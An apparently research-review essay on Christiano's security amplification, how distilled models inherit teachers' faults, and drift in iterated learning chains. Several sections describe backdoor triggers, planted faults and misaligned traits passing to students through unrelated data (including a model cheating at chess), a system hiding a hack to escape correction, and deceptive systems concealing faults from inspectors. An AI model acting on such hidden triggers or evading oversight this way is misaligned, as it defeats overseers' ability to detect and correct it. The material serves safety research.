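Christiano applied the idea to three hypothetical weaknesses. In the simplest, an agent fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, a certain unknown phrase. Under meta-execution, a separate copy of the agent can read each word and answer questions about it, while other copies work out what the sentence means from pointers to those readers, so no copy has to see the words in order. The copies might still write the phrase themselves, so they vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular unusual phrase. If the phrase still appears occasionally, the resulting failures are random, and voting can handle them. The method would fail if the phrase were common, but an agent with that weakness would not be secure enough to start from.

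Spreading the work across rounds can make reading every message word by word less slow than it sounds. Once a system has learned to handle sentences safely by splitting them into words, the next round only has to split a long message into sentences.

An unreasonably convincing argument is harder to make safe, because someone eventually has to judge it. Christiano worried that systems more capable than humans might be able to persuade people of almost anything. In meta-execution, the copies would judge the argument's steps separately, asking, for example, whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. Another copy would then read the record of these judgements and ask whether someone who had reasoned this way ought to be convinced. If one step was faulty, splitting it further might expose the flaw.

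Some judgements can't be split into parts, and a person may answer a question within twenty seconds without knowing where the answer came from. An attacker could make a decision depend on one of the few intuitions that are badly wrong, and people may be especially easy to mislead with unfamiliar questions. Christiano suggested asking the question in many randomly varied forms, looking for reasons to distrust that kind of intuition, and treating the answer as only one piece of evidence. He wasn't sure on what grounds anyone could call an intuition a weakness if it survived these checks.

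Goldwasser and colleagues prove that random variation can work for some tasks. In their simplest example, a program adds numbers modulo n, so totals wrap round at n as hours do on a clock. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u's cancel, leaving x + y. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over 101 different values of u is wrong only about 1% of the time. This works even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong, because each vote uses different inputs.

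Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to models whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and to simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. It neutralises backdoors without finding them, by reconstructing the answer to a question from the model's answers to random other questions. A planner can't use it to choose between two transit designs, because that choice follows no such formula. The planner could ask about slightly different versions of the designs instead, but this is a weaker defence because an attacker can corrupt every input close to the target without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy.

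### An argument that survives every inspection

The convincing argument led Christiano to a possible limit on the whole plan. Suppose the copies find an argument convincing, then inspect the record of how they judged it and find that convincing too. They inspect the record of the inspection, with the same result, and so on. Most tricks would fail at some level, so extra levels force the attacker to search for longer. An argument that survives every level is a fixed point, because further inspection changes nothing. If F is the cost of finding one, the attacker never has to pay more than F:

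cost after n rounds = min(10^(8+n), L, F)

With F at 10¹⁵ and L higher, the gains end after seven rounds, and better training methods would not help.

Christiano found it very hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument that people would still accept after examining every stage of their own reasoning. They would be accepting it for reasons they endorse, and it's unclear what would make that unreasonable. This is a fair reply when the inspectors' standards are sound. But the inspectors are copies of one agent, and if they share a bad rule of reasoning, each will approve of the others' use of it. A conspiracy theory that treats missing evidence as proof of a cover-up works a little like this. Anyone who accepts that rule can check every step and find nothing wrong, although an outsider would question the rule.

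### Harmless parts that do harm together

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* records a $3,000 award to a commenter, eric_langlois, for an objection to meta-execution. Meta-execution is Turing complete, so it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. One copy could look up a symbol in the attacker's text, another could find the rule for that symbol, and a third could write down the result. Each step would be harmless, but together the copies would run the attacker's program. Langlois argued that useful systems acquire this ability very easily, so designers would struggle to keep it out.

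Developers might accept that harmful inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find. Turing completeness doesn't rule this out, since it concerns what some input could do, not how long an attacker would need to find it. But it does mean that developers can't infer that the group is safe from the safety of each message. Langlois, crediting William Saunders, added that copies with a narrow view are also worse at noticing an attack spread across many messages.

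A group of copies can go wrong in this way without an attacker. In Christiano's example, one copy estimates what the user wants and another works out which behaviour best fits that estimate. Together they act on the estimate as if it were certain, and such a system may try to stop the user from correcting it. Christiano later recommended asking what to do *given that* the estimate is only a best guess. An overseer must understand the danger to word the question that way, so good intentions in each copy are not enough.

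### What gets lost in small pieces

The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for an objection about knowledge that people can't put into words. A good translator of French relies on a feel for both languages that works only on whole sentences. If no copy may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may have no French left and only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and proposed relying on an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. That range is very narrow, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 100 million two-word phrases. Large groups would make up for it by learning from outside sources, including human experts.

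In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) argued that corrigibility may depend on the same kind of knowledge. To be helpful and keep a user in control, an assistant must understand what an ambiguous request means and what the user would object to. Copies that see only fragments would take requests too literally without realising it. Consulting outside experts brings back the original trade-off, because large pieces of their advice could carry an attack and small pieces could leave out what matters.

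Christiano answered that misunderstanding a user is different from working against one. Wei Dai's test case was an AI system that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and thought a reasonably capable system would avoid it. He would call the system incorrigible only if, for example, it hid the hack to avoid correction. The disagreement depends on whether fragments carry enough understanding for a system to recognise when it is escaping correction, and neither side had evidence on that.

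Christiano later added a note to the original proposal that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. In the prize discussion, he said he had to lower his goals for security amplification because of one comment, although he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

### Whether safety requires this much security

Before Christiano published the proposal in October 2016, Wei Dai asked whether AI safety had to include robustness to adversarial inputs, and hoped that it didn't. Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary. He said a vastly smarter attacker could always get in, for example by breaking into the building, but he wanted protection against attackers no smarter than the best AI system that the available computing power could produce.

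Wei Dai doubted that this made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure or finding its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a precise definition of "no smarter than", and defenders can't count on finding every weakness that a slightly smarter attacker could. Human judges would also fail to recognise some catastrophic failures, so the testers they train would miss them too.

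Security amplification was Christiano's attempt at a third approach, which removes weaknesses without anyone having to identify them. The addition example shows that this is possible in principle. Wei Dai's hope that such protection is unnecessary is hard to sustain for a system that optimises heavily, because its own search can find harmful inputs even when nobody is attacking it.

### What followed

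Little work has continued under the original names. One reader who later searched the LessWrong forum, where much of this discussion took place, found only one passing mention of either term in three years. Christiano turned to whether large teams of limited reasoners can do every kind of reasoning. *Towards formalizing universality* defines a standard for this, which requires a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation.

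Goldwasser and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 analysis by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, which treats a backdoor as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender has to recognise the trigger. Even with unlimited computing power, the defender can reliably do this only if the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs, and that share shrinks as the class of possible functions becomes more flexible. Large neural networks are very flexible, so this result is discouraging for defending them.

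The structure of meta-execution has since reappeared as a way to make models more capable. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model. The top-level model initially sees only details such as the text's length and opening words, and writes code that examines pieces and calls models on them. On a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one level of calls, and 76 with up to three. But on questions about computer code, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without such calls and 56 with one level. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which each copy of the model reads only its own subproblem and passes back only the answer.

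These results bear on what Christiano considered the biggest uncertainty, whether meta-execution can work at all. They are encouraging about what it can do, but the tasks used ordinary text, and a piece of hostile text could still contain a complete attack. Christiano had proposed a more direct experiment. Researchers would pick a simple idea and test whether a group could make good decisions without any member encountering it, even when an attacker wrote the input to introduce it. Researchers could use language models as the members, repeat the experiment thousands of times, and measure whether the attacker's task gets harder from one round to the next.

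## Checking what a distilled model inherits from its teacher

In each round, an amplified overseer, the teacher, is distilled into a student. Amplification may make a group of copies harder to attack, but only the student goes on to the next round.

A student model may have learned a weakness from its teacher, distillation may have introduced it, or the two models may share it because they have the same architecture or training data. The fix depends on the source. Correcting the teacher's answers removes a weakness the student learned from them, but not one that any model of the same design would develop.

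### Comparing the student with a twin

Developers can separate the three sources by training a second model with the same architecture, starting weights and training questions as the student, but with correct answers that don't come from the teacher. They then give the same inputs to the teacher, the student and the second model.

| Teacher | Twin | Student | Likely source of the student's failure |
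|---|---|---|---|
| fails | works | fails | copied from the teacher |
| works | works | fails | added by distillation |
| fails | fails | fails | shared architecture or data |
| works | fails | fails | the student's own architecture or data |

Comparing a student with one twin is not enough, because two training runs differ by chance. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ten students of each kind per teacher, and more than 4,000 models in all. Besides twins, they trained students of a dummy teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability. If the dummy's students fail in the same way as the real teacher's, the training method is a likelier cause than the teacher's answers. They used these controls to measure how closely students resemble their teachers overall, but the controls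 would also work for checking for single weaknesses.

In a small language model that predicted the next character of Shakespeare's plays, students disagreed with their teacher on 18% of characters, while twins disagreed with it on 25%. Where the teacher was wrong, students agreed with it up to 10 percentage points more often than the best control did, but where it was right, the difference was only about 2 points. Part of this gap probably arises because twins already get most of the right answers on their own, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

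A more accurate teacher can pass on more errors. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained image classifiers on varied versions of each picture, the teacher's accuracy on new images rose from 61% to 64%, but its students' extra agreement with its mistakes also rose, from about 0.2 points to about 12. The less accurate teacher had matched its training labels almost perfectly, so its students learned little from it on those images beyond the labels themselves.

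In later rounds of iterated amplification, nobody has correct answers to the hardest questions, so developers can't use those answers to train an otherwise identical model to compare with the distilled one. They could instead make the comparison on tasks with known answers, or train the second model on answers from a different overseer.

### Errors that a stronger student corrects

A student can also do better than its teacher. Burns and co-authors found in 2023 that GPT-4, trained on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, outperformed that model by nearly 20% on language tasks. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out which of the teacher's errors survive. They treat each model as a fixed set of internal features, some of which dominate its behaviour on new inputs. The student copies an error only if its own dominant features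 can express it:

copied error = P_s(I − P_w)y

Here y is the list of correct answers. P_w keeps the part of those answers that the teacher's main features can express, so (I − P_w)y is what the teacher gets wrong. P_s then keeps the part of that error that the student's main features can express.

In their example, the correct answer y has mean zero and variance one. The teacher's only input is a mixture of y and unrelated noise z, and its best estimate is 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error therefore has two parts, 0.4y and 0.49z, which contribute 0.16 and 0.24 to a mean squared error of 0.40. The student has a feature that equals y but none that matches the noise, so it learns to output 0.6y, and its mean squared error is 0.16.

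For example, y could be how far a bus route's passenger numbers are above or below average. The student would then drop the teacher's random errors but, like the teacher, still underestimate every difference from the average by 40%. A third system with the same clean feature would copy the student's 0.6y exactly, so this error would stay at 0.16 no matter how many rounds followed.

The theory describes training that only adjusts how a model combines fixed features, but experiments with 150 small models and 52 language models suggest that it is useful beyond that case. The overlap between what the teacher can't express and what the student can express strongly predicted the student's error, even when Xue and colleagues retrained whole language models. Developers can calculate this overlap without knowing the correct answers, so they could use it in late rounds, but it predicts the size of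 the inherited error and not its content.

### Attacks, and resistance to them

Distillation can also make two models vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained students on other models' answers to harmless requests. Attacks that worked on a student were more likely to work on its teacher after this training than before it. Each student was compared with itself before distillation and came from a different model family than its teacher, so a shared design can't explain the increase. Because the experiment measured transfer from student to teacher, it is weaker evidence that attacks on a teacher will work on its student.

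Resistance to attack is harder to pass on. In adversarial distillation, a student learns to match a robust teacher's answers on images that an attacker has slightly altered. Goldblum and co-authors showed in 2020 that this could make the student robust too. Zi and co-authors reported in 2021 that the benefit levels off as teachers become more robust. Researchers often attribute this to the student's smaller capacity, according to *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025).

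In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. They compared two teachers using five distillation methods. One teacher's students classified 40.7% of attacked images correctly on average, and the other's classified 50.6%. On ordinary images the averages were 84.3% and 85.1%, so a normal accuracy test would barely have distinguished the two groups.

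The difference came from images that the student could not learn to classify robustly. For one small type of network, Lee and Chung found 5,217 training images that none of their 60 differently trained models classified robustly. A teacher with more capacity may classify such images confidently, using features that the student can't represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorising irrelevant details of each image, which attackers can then exploit. The better teacher's predictions for these images had low confidence, so its students could match them without memorising such details.

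An amplified overseer may well resemble the worse teacher, since it can also be confident about questions that are too hard for the student. The evidence comes from image classifiers, but the remedy would be easy to test on language models. Developers could find the questions that students repeatedly fail to learn, then remove them or lower the overseer's stated confidence in its answers to them.

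### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and found that misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. In their tests, the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

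Their explanation depends on the shared starting point. Suppose training moved the teacher's parameters by a small step d. For any input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. If a student at the same starting point takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJd, and

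d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whether the input is about owls or numbers. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its matrix is different.

The proof covers only a single training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit reading, the student matched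 the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, which is chance.

In language models, the trait seems to correspond to a direction in internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activity. They found that training shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction, and that undoing this shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. For four of the 16 animals tested in one model, adding the teacher's shift directly had no effect on the model's preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

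### How far the effect reaches

Researchers have disagreed about when subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all the model's weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It was also fragile when the system prompt changed. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%.

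Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A student trained on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats named cats as its favourite 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when only the smallest add-on was trained. But other ways of restraining the student, such as penalising large changes to its weights, also strengthened the effect. So did more unique data, and with enough of it the effect appeared even when all the student's weights were trained. A developer therefore can't rely on cautious training or a larger dataset to remove a hidden trait.

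A shared base model helps a student inherit its teacher's preferences, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and the order of the training data in small language models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students trained on number lists showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points.

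Sharing a model with the teacher did not consistently increase transfer when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In that setting, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Some models were good at transmitting a preference but poor at acquiring one. Finding no inherited preference in one student therefore doesn't show that the teacher has nothing to pass on.

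Most of these tests concern harmless preferences, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a planted fault. They trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number lists the teacher had produced. The student replied in French to 23.5% of questions with women's names and to none with men's names. In another test, a teacher cheated in every game of chess against an opponent it could not beat fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of control teachers.

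Planted faults can therefore survive distillation even when the training data contains no examples of them. In these tests, the faults were weaker after distillation, and how strongly they transferred depended heavily on the training set-up. They might fade over several rounds, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that research on subliminal learning has concentrated on a single round of distillation, unlike research on how models lose rare content over generations.

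Iterated amplification would probably favour hidden transfer, because developers have good reasons to start every student from the same base model. Changing the base model each round should weaken the effect but might not eliminate it. Existing ways to prevent the transfer require developers to know the trait in advance, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

Tests for unknown traits need to be broad, because a direct question can miss them. Feng and colleagues found that some student models, when asked for their favourite animal, answered "Qwen", the name of their base model. But these students still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers such as short stories.

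### Inspection by the amplified predecessor

Since reading the training data isn't enough, developers also have to examine the student itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a check called intermittent oversight. Before a new system becomes the next round's assistant, a human helped by copies of the previous system looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. The human can attack the new system with difficult inputs and use transparency tools, which partly reveal its internal workings. If the human finds a serious fault, the developers repair the system or start again.

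This check relies on the inspecting team being at least as capable as anything the student learned to imitate. But distillation has to compress the team's work into a much faster system, and Hubinger notes that the student may end up stronger than the team it imitates. Even a team stronger than the student could miss a fault if hiding one is easier than finding it. The checks must also come often enough to catch deception when it first appears, because a deceptive system may later learn to conceal it.

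The inspector's assistants are copies of the system that helped teach the student, so they may share a fault the student inherited and fail to detect it. A sound inspection would therefore include some tests that don't depend on that system, such as tasks with known answers.

Hubinger suggests looking for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify than the absence of deception itself. One candidate is myopia. A myopic system chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the overseer would say, and not by the output's later consequences. It is uncertain whether transparency tools could verify even myopia, and a student that is too opaque may never pass the check.

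### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

Ordinary adversarial training finds inputs that make a system fail and trains the system on them. This can't cover inputs that testers are unable to create. For example, a transit system's AI might sabotage the network only after receiving an order with a government's secret digital signature. Testers can't forge the signature, but they can describe the order. Relaxed adversarial training searches for such descriptions in place of the inputs themselves. The amplified overseer estimates how likely the system would be to behave unacceptably if it met an input that fits the description, and training tries to reduce two quantities together:

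loss = imitation error + λ × estimated probability of unacceptable behaviour

The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

The method fails if the overseer's estimates are poor. Nobody can run the system on an input that exists only as a description, so the overseer has to predict the system's behaviour from an understanding of its internal workings. If the overseer misses the mechanism that recognises the signature, the estimated probability will be close to zero and training will change nothing. A vague description, such as "a message that makes sabotage seem justified", might also cover inputs that could never occur, and training against them could make the system worse at its job for no benefit.

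A system trained on the overseer's estimate can also improve its score by changing whatever the overseer looks at while keeping the dangerous behaviour. Intermittent oversight has less of this problem because its verdict isn't part of the training loss, although developers who discard every rejected system and try again are still selecting for systems that pass. A low estimate after relaxed adversarial training is weak evidence of safety because the system was trained to produce one, so developers would need a second inspection method that they had never used in training.

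## Predicting drift when each learner imitates the last

The best-developed theory of repeated imitation comes from the study of language, because people learn to speak from others who learned the same way. Psychologists call this iterated learning. Its simplest form is a transmission chain, a series of learners who each learn only from the previous learner's output.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Each learner starts with a prior, which is what it expects before seeing any data. It sees a fixed number of examples from the previous learner and updates its expectations by Bayes' rule:

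P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the set of examples, P(h) is the prior probability of h, and P(d | h) is the probability that someone following h would produce those examples. P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then picks one hypothesis at random, with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, and follows it to produce examples for the next learner. All the learners have the same prior.

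### Two rules for choosing a transit design

Suppose an expert planner's rule is to recommend the more accessible of two transit designs. A learner sees one of the expert's verdicts and considers two possible rules, choosing the more accessible design or choosing the cheaper one. Its prior is 60% for the cost rule and 40% for the access rule. In half of all cases the same design is both cheaper and more accessible, so the verdict doesn't help the learner distinguish the rules. Planners pick the wrong design 5% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish used these values in an example with two languages.

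A learner whose teacher follows the access rule can wrongly pick the cost rule in three ways. Half the time the verdict is uninformative, and the learner picks the cost rule with its prior probability of 60%. In 47.5% of cases the verdict supports the access rule, but the learner still picks the cost rule 7.3% of the time. In the other 2.5% the expert's mistaken verdict supports the cost rule, and the learner picks it 96.6% of the time. Altogether, the learner switches to the cost rule 35.9% of the time in one round. A learner whose teacher follows the cost rule switches to the access rule 23.9% of the time.

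The chain therefore drifts towards the cost rule until switches to and from it are equally common. This happens when 60% of learners follow the cost rule, because 0.6 × 23.9% and 0.4 × 35.9% are both about 14.4%. This balance point equals the prior and doesn't depend on the expert's own rule.

Each round keeps 1 − 0.359 − 0.239, or about 40%, of the distance from the prior, so what remains of the expert's influence shrinks every round. A growth factor below one was desirable in the earlier recursion because there it multiplied errors.

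Giving each learner more examples slows the loss but does not change the end result. The table shows the chance that a learner follows the expert's rule.

| Rounds | One example per learner | Ten examples per learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 5 | 41% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 50 | 40% | 67% |
| 100 | 40% | 52% |
| In the long run | 40% | 40% |

With ten examples, a test of a single round would find a loss of about 1%, which could easily pass for acceptable noise.

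The result holds for any number of hypotheses. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, its examples come from the mixture the next learner expects, so the next learner's choice follows the prior too. Any other starting distribution moves closer to the prior each round. The main exception is a chain in which different hypotheses never produce the same example and no learner makes mistakes, so every later learner keeps the first learner's hypothesis.

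### Learners that always pick the likeliest rule

The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. In the transit example, an uninformative verdict always leads to the cost rule, because its probability is 60% and the access rule's is 40%. A learner taught the access rule therefore adopts the cost rule 52.5% of the time, while a learner taught the cost rule switches only after a misleading mistake, which happens 2.5% of the time. In the long run, about 95% of learners follow the cost rule.

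A slight preference for the cost rule has become a near certainty, and the final figure is the same for any prior on that rule between just over 50% and 95%. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can also be read as a search for the single most probable hypothesis. If that reading is right, a distillation chain could exaggerate its students' weak biases.

### What happened in human chains

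In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported experiments in which one person looked at a picture and redrew it from memory, and the next person worked from that drawing. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) retells the best-known case, in which an owl became a cat after 20 drawings. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, which describes a similar convergence in AI systems, Bartlett suspected that people simplify, emphasise particular details and fit material to what they already know. But nobody had measured people's expectations about owls and cats beforehand, so the drawings couldn't properly test whether chains end at the prior.

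A later experiment used a task with a bias known from earlier research, which is that people learning how one quantity depends on another tend to expect a straight, rising line. In the experiment, 288 psychology students learned how the width of one bar determined the height of another. Each practised on 50 pairs with feedback, then predicted the heights for 50 widths without feedback. Those predictions became the next student's practice pairs, and no student knew that anyone else would learn from their answers.

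The students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 had settled on a rising line, usually within a few students. Three ended with a falling line, and one never settled. Of the eight chains that began with a falling line, only two still had one after nine students.

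These exceptions are consistent with the theory, which predicts a spread of outcomes in proportion to the prior. Thirty-two short chains are too few to measure that spread precisely. The chains with random starts produced orderly data even though their first students had nothing to learn, so consistent answers late in a chain are not evidence that it has preserved anything.

### Languages that became easier to copy

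In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) passed an invented language along chains of participants. The language named 27 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. Each picture started with its own random word. A participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words, then typed a word for each of the 27, and those answers became the next participant's language. Participants thought they were copying an alien language as well as they could.

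After ten participants, the number of different words had fallen from 27 to between two and five in all four chains. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything moving horizontally and "poi" anything spiralling, while only bouncing objects still had different words for different shapes. The languages also became much easier to pass on. Late in some chains, participants reproduced their predecessor's words perfectly, including those for the 13 pictures they hadn't studied.

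In these chains, a developer who compared each learner only with its teacher would have recorded steady improvement, but comparing the learners' languages with the first one would have shown that most of the original distinctions were gone.

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguity from the training examples. If a word stood for several pictures, the next participant saw it with only one of them. Participants didn't know about this filter, which simulated a need to communicate. After ten participants, each of the four chains still had between 12 and 23 different words. In one chain, nearly every word had separate parts for colour, shape and movement, so participants could work out words they had never seen.

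The filter kept the language expressive, but the language still changed, since the original random words had no such parts. A check on training data can likewise block one kind of decay while letting the content change in other ways. To preserve a particular rule, developers would have to check for it.

Each experiment had four chains, so the details are uncertain. *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* reanalysed the data and found that structure rose and then seemed to fall, which it attributed to chance in a small sample. Researchers also disagree about how much the chain itself contributes. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) attributes structure to a trade-off between being easy to learn and being useful for communication. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) found that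 groups of four people who talked to one another developed structured languages within a single generation, without any new learners.

### How many examples keep a lesson alive

Chazelle and Wang asked what it would take for the original lesson to last forever. Their answer is to let the number of examples grow slowly. The original lesson survives every round with probability at least 1 − ε if learner t receives

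m(t) = (4/d²) × ln(nt/(εp))

examples, where:

- n is the number of hypotheses the learners consider.
- p is the prior probability they give to the original one.
- ε is the acceptable chance of losing it at any point in the whole chain, so it is not a failure rate per round here.
- d is the distance between the original hypothesis and its closest rival.

The distance depends on how often two hypotheses produce the same examples. If they give example i the probabilities a(i) and b(i), then

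d² = 1 − (Σ √(a(i)b(i)))²

It is zero for two hypotheses that behave identically and one for two that never produce the same example.

With d = 0.5, n = 10, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the factor 4/d² is 16. The first learner then needs 16 × ln(2,000), or about 122 examples, and the hundredth needs 16 × ln(200,000), or about 195. The last column uses Chazelle and Wang's tighter schedule, (1/d²) × ln(n(1 − p)t⁴/(ε²p)).

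| Round | Main schedule | Tighter schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 42 |
| 10 | 158 | 79 |
| 100 | 195 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 232 | 152 |
| 1,000,000 | 343 | 263 |

In either schedule, a chain ten times as long needs only about 37 more examples in its last round.

### Why the chances of loss must have a finite sum

The proof starts with one round. A rival can replace the original only if examples of the original look as though the rival could have produced them. Each further example makes this less likely. Adding up all the rivals, Chazelle and Wang show that the chance of losing the original in round t is at most

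½ × √(n(1 − p)/p) × e^(−d²m(t)/2)

At d = 0.5, each extra example lowers this limit by about 12%.

The chance of losing the lesson at some point is at most the sum of the chances for each round. If every round has the same upper bound, however small, the sum of the bounds grows forever and the guarantee eventually fails. The same happens if the bound for round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also grows without limit. A bound proportional to 1/t² keeps the total finite, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The bound falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a number that grows with the logarithm of t is enough to make it fall as 1/t². Risk allowances that shrink each round also rely on the total staying finite.

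The main schedule is very cautious. For the values above, the limits add up to less than two in a million, although the target was 5%. If the length of the chain is known, the sessions don't need to grow. By the same inequality, 74 examples in every round keep the total chance of loss below 5% over 100 rounds.

The number of examples needed depends far more on the distance between the rules than on the prior. If p falls from 0.1 to one in a million, each learner needs only about 184 more examples. But if two rules give the same verdict on 999 questions in 1,000 and opposite verdicts on the last, d² is about 0.002, and with the other values unchanged the main schedule requires about 15,000 examples in round one and 24,000 in round 100. Nearly all of those examples are wasted on questions where the rules agree. A teacher who knew where the rules differed could choose better examples, but the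 most worrying rival rules may be ones that nobody has thought of.

### Lessons that can shift by small amounts

The formula fails when hypotheses form a continuous range, because there is always another hypothesis closer than any given distance. Chazelle and Wang analyse a case in which each learner estimates a number, and both beliefs and noise follow bell curves.

Suppose the expert values an hour of passengers' time at $20, while the learners' prior centres on $10 and carries as much weight as one example. If each learner gets nine examples, the average estimate moves a tenth of the way towards $10 each round. It falls to $19 after one round, about $13.50 after ten and $11.20 after 20, but never by more than $1 in a round, which is too little to look like a change of values.

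Each learner loses roughly 1/m(t) of the remaining distance. These losses have a finite sum only if the number of examples grows at least slightly faster than the number of rounds. One schedule that satisfies the theorem keeps the average within 50 cents of $20, but the number of examples it requires rises from 220 in round one to about 35,000 in round 100. Preserving a value that can shift gradually, such as how much lower cost should count against poorer service, therefore takes many more examples than preserving a choice among a few distinct rules.

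Learners need far fewer examples when they can also learn from earlier teachers. If each learner picks its teacher at random from the original expert and all earlier learners, the number of examples has to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of t. A late learner rarely draws the expert, but it often draws an early learner, whose estimate has drifted less.

### How far the analogy with distillation goes

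In distillation, the prior corresponds to everything that makes some behaviours easier for a new system to learn than others, including its architecture, pretraining and training method. This fits Griffiths and Kalish's interpretation of the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply the idea to language models and describe the match as a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence. They restart each generation from the same base model, which keeps the prior fixed.

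A fixed prior pulls in the same direction every round, so errors add up instead of cancelling, and the direction of drift is easier to predict. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains of GPT-4's own predictions to estimate its priors. Developers might do the same with a base model to see which way a distillation chain is likely to drift. Alternating between base models may not average out their biases, because stronger biases tend to dominate in mixed chains, according to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*.

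Several assumptions behind this prediction fail, some in ways that reduce drift and others in ways that increase it. Zhu and Griffiths warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so the exact probabilities don't carry over. Distillation can use millions of examples, far more than the human participants saw, which should make the loss in each round much smaller. But the theorem requires p to be above zero, and a student that can't represent the overseer's rule will not learn it from any number of examples.

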